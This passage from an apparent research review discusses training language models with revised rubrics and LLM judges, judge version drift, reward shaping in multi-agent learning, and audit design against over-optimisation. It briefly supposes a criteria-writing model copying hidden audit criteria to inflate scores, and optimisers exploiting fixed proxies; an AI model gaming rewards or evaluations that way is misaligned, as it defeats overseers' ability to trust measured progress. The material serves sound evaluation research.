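| Add a fixed core, checked in a separate call | 16 |

Revising criteria and rescoring the scripts added only 7.8% to the number of model calls in Tian and colleagues' training, because revisions affected about three in ten groups and one call rescored all eight scripts in a group. But the resulting ranking holds only for the newest rubric, and the next rubric may reverse it. Putting every candidate on one scale would require scoring each one on every rubric, which after 100 rounds would take 80,000 calls instead of 800.

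Pairwise comparison needs no common scale, since the judge only decides which of two candidates is better under the current criteria. It can also reveal differences that don't show up when candidates are scored separately. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model that scored ten candidates one at a time gave all of them 9 or 9.5 out of 10. The system therefore added a second pass that showed up to ten candidates side by side and told the model to look for concrete differences. But comparisons within a round can't show whether the current winner is better than the winner from ten rounds earlier.

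Scores can be compared across steps if every rubric includes the same few core criteria and only the scores on those criteria are compared. The systems of Guan and colleagues and Shao and colleagues already keep a base rubric alongside their changing criteria. Checking the core in a separate call uses more compute but is probably safer, since *LLM Judges as Raters* found that scoring each trait in its own call halved the halo effect. The core stops separating candidates once they all satisfy it, and if it decides which candidates survive, it becomes a fixed proxy that can be over-optimised.

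Scoring a few fixed answers under each new metric and correcting for the average shift does not make scores comparable if the new metric also changes how answers rank. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept the rubric fixed, replaced three judges with newer versions, and compared the scores for several hundred research proposals. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some of this was noise, but the selection changed by 12 to 35 percentage points more than when they ran the same judge twice.

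The newer Qwen judge was mostly more lenient, which a correction can partly fix. The newer Gemma judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction worked. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no correction could recover the differences between them. A new rubric could plausibly cause any of these changes, although the experiment varied only the judge.

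### Learning from rewards that keep changing

Old scores do more damage when a system continues to learn from them. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with teams of three simulated agents. A small language model turned an operator's instruction, such as to avoid collisions, into weights for five features of the situation. The weighted sum of the features in a situation s is its potential, Φ(s). Each move from s to s′ then earned a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

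F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bonus works like paying a hiker for every metre climbed and charging them for every metre descended, so the total depends only on the starting and ending heights. For the same reason, a fixed potential can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

Keddouri and colleagues give four reasons why learning becomes unstable when the language model keeps reissuing the weights:

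- The bonuses no longer cancel along the way, so they can favour the wrong policy.
- The agents learn from a buffer of 5,000 past episodes, whose stored rewards reflect old weights.
- The objective moves faster than the agents can adapt to it.
- The agents' estimates of future reward become noisier, because they build on rewards that change.

The experiment compared three ways of changing the weights: using new weights in every episode, moving only a fifth of the way towards each new set, and keeping them fixed for long phases. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

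| Task | No bonus | New weights every episode | Smoothed | Frozen in phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 74.4 | 15.2 | 86.7 | 84.1 |
| Foraging together | 0.1 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| Simulated combat | 98.8 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

All five runs on the landmark task collapsed, ending between 11.7% and 18.0%. The bonus was only about 5% of the size of the ordinary reward, so it didn't cause the collapse simply by outweighing that reward. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that reissuing weights is most dangerous when agents already perform fairly well without the bonus, but this remains a hypothesis because there was only one task at each level of performance.

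Their explanation of the collapse is less well supported. The weights changed only between episodes, so the bonuses still cancelled within each one. They also didn't vary the size of the buffer or the frequency of the changes, which would have tested the causes separately. In another experiment, they combined the agents' value estimates with a simple sum instead of a network and kept the rest of the training the same. Reissuing the weights then gave 75.2%, compared with 80.0% without a bonus, a gap well within the variation between runs. Outdated rewards in the buffer therefore can't explain the collapse alone.

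Most rubric training is also less exposed to this problem, because GRPO typically scores fresh answers, updates the policy and then discards the answers, so few outdated rewards remain. The objective can still change too fast for the policy to keep up, so it is sensible to limit each change. Tian and colleagues' rule does this by replacing criteria that every answer satisfies. Such a criterion adds the same points to each answer, so removing it leaves their order unchanged.

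On a fixed test scored from 0 to 100, their method reached 75.8 and fixed rubrics reached 72.0. A version of DR Tulu's method adapted to the same task reached 70.4, so, like POW3R, it did worse than keeping the criteria fixed.

### Fixed or moving reference answers

A system can keep the reference answers constant instead of some of the criteria. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *RRC*, for training with a judge that compares answers in pairs. An answer earns a reward of 0.1 for each reference answer it beats.

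If the references come from the current policy, they improve as the policy does. The same answer might beat six of eight references early in training and earn 0.6, then later beat only three and earn 0.3. Wang and colleagues show that references from the current policy shift the objective with every update, whereas references from a frozen model keep it fixed. Fixed references also make progress measurable, because a policy compared with its own current answers wins about half the time however good it becomes.

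This argument is weaker for GRPO than it looks, because a drop that affects every answer equally cancels out. Fixed references can also saturate once every answer beats all of them.

Wang and colleagues' other method comes close to a direct test. It ranks the eight current answers against one another, so each answer's opponents improve with the policy. On Arena-Hard, fixed references did better in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. On AlpacaEval, they ranged from 2.0 points worse to 1.3 points better. Keeping the references still seems to help a little, but ranking the current answers also worked well.

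Fixed references save judge calls only when there are few of them, although the paper presents them as the option that needs fewer calls. Comparing eight answers with one another takes 28 calls, while comparing them with eight references takes 64. References would save calls here only if there were three or fewer.

The choice of reference model also affects the rankings. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared model rankings based on comparisons with a single reference model to rankings based on comparisons between all pairs. The rank correlation was 0.965 with GPT-4.5 as the reference but 0.835 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

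### What an audit needs

Training scores can't show that changing the criteria has prevented over-optimisation, because scores from different steps measure different things. Testing whether it has requires a separate audit that uses the same prompts, criteria and judge throughout. Neither the optimiser nor the criteria writer should have access to the audit. If the writer knew the audit's criteria, it could copy them into the training rubrics, and the audit score would rise even if nothing else improved.

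Keeping the judge fixed takes care. According to *LLM Judges as Raters*, upgrading a hosted judge to a newer version shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and another version became unavailable during the study. Experimenters should therefore save every output they audit so that a replacement judge can rescore them. Regularly rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in that study.

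The audit's judge should come from a different model family than the judge and criteria writer used in training. Running one judge repeatedly is a poor substitute. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored emotional-support conversations on scales from 1 to 10 and found noise of 0.095 between repeated runs of one judge and 1.439 between judges from different families.

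They also found that an average can hide a large decline. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, but the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32. An audit should therefore report the score for each quality separately.

Human ratings are the best check on errors that all the models share, and even a small number can be useful. Because GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the main test, Tian and colleagues also asked five doctoral students to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote each one. The students preferred the script from the model trained with changing criteria in 38 pairs and the script from the model trained with fixed criteria in 13. Counting the other nine pairs as half a win each gives the model trained with changing criteria a win rate of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 81%. But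 the students studied computer science, so they may have missed faults a screenwriter would notice.

People should judge the answers rather than the rubrics, because even experts can struggle to tell which of two rubrics is better. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives an example in which a rubric with two added style criteria ranks a wrong answer above the correct answer, "Canberra".

The audit should also cover all of training. When Keddouri and colleagues tried different amounts of smoothing, one run peaked at 85.5% but ended at 57.5%, while another peaked at 85.0% and was still there at the end. The two runs look equally good if only their best scores are reported, but a reader who sees only the final scores can't tell that the first run ever did well.

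Finally, the audit needs a matching run with fixed criteria, at equal optimisation pressure and continued well past its peak. Tian and colleagues ran a careful short version of this control. They copied a partly trained model, including its optimiser state and data order, and trained one copy with the original rubric and the other with a revised one. After 20 steps, the copy trained with the revised rubric scored 0.79 points higher out of 100. But both rubrics stayed fixed during those steps, so the result shows that the new rubric was better than the old one but leaves open whether continual change prevents a later decline.

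Equal numbers of steps don't guarantee a fair comparison either. With fixed rubrics, Ding and colleagues needed 32 judge calls per step. Their method scores each answer on four rubrics, which takes four times as many scores. Averaging more scores reduces noise by itself, so the fixed-rubric run should get the same number of judge calls.

### When the audit becomes a target

An audit can become a target even if the optimiser never has access to it. Every time designers use it to choose a checkpoint, a setting or a method, they select for whatever scores well on it, including anything it scores too highly by mistake. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the audit's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring one will appear about 1.9 points better than average. If the designers also try ten settings, making 200 checkpoints, this gap grows to about 2.7 points. Using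 more test prompts reduces this noise, but not the judge's biases.

In a mild case, Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints with AlpacaEval's scoring procedure and then reported AlpacaEval results. The different prompts and final judge limited the problem, but the choice still favoured models that suit that style of evaluation. Consulting an audit only a few times may do little harm. Zhang and Yang found no moderate or large inflation after six rounds of revising proposals against a judge, but a long project may consult its audit hundreds of times.

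The practical answer is to keep two evaluations, one that designers can use as often as they like to make choices and another that they use only once those choices are final. If they then change the system because of the second result, they have used that evaluation for selection too, and their next claim needs new prompts and new human ratings.
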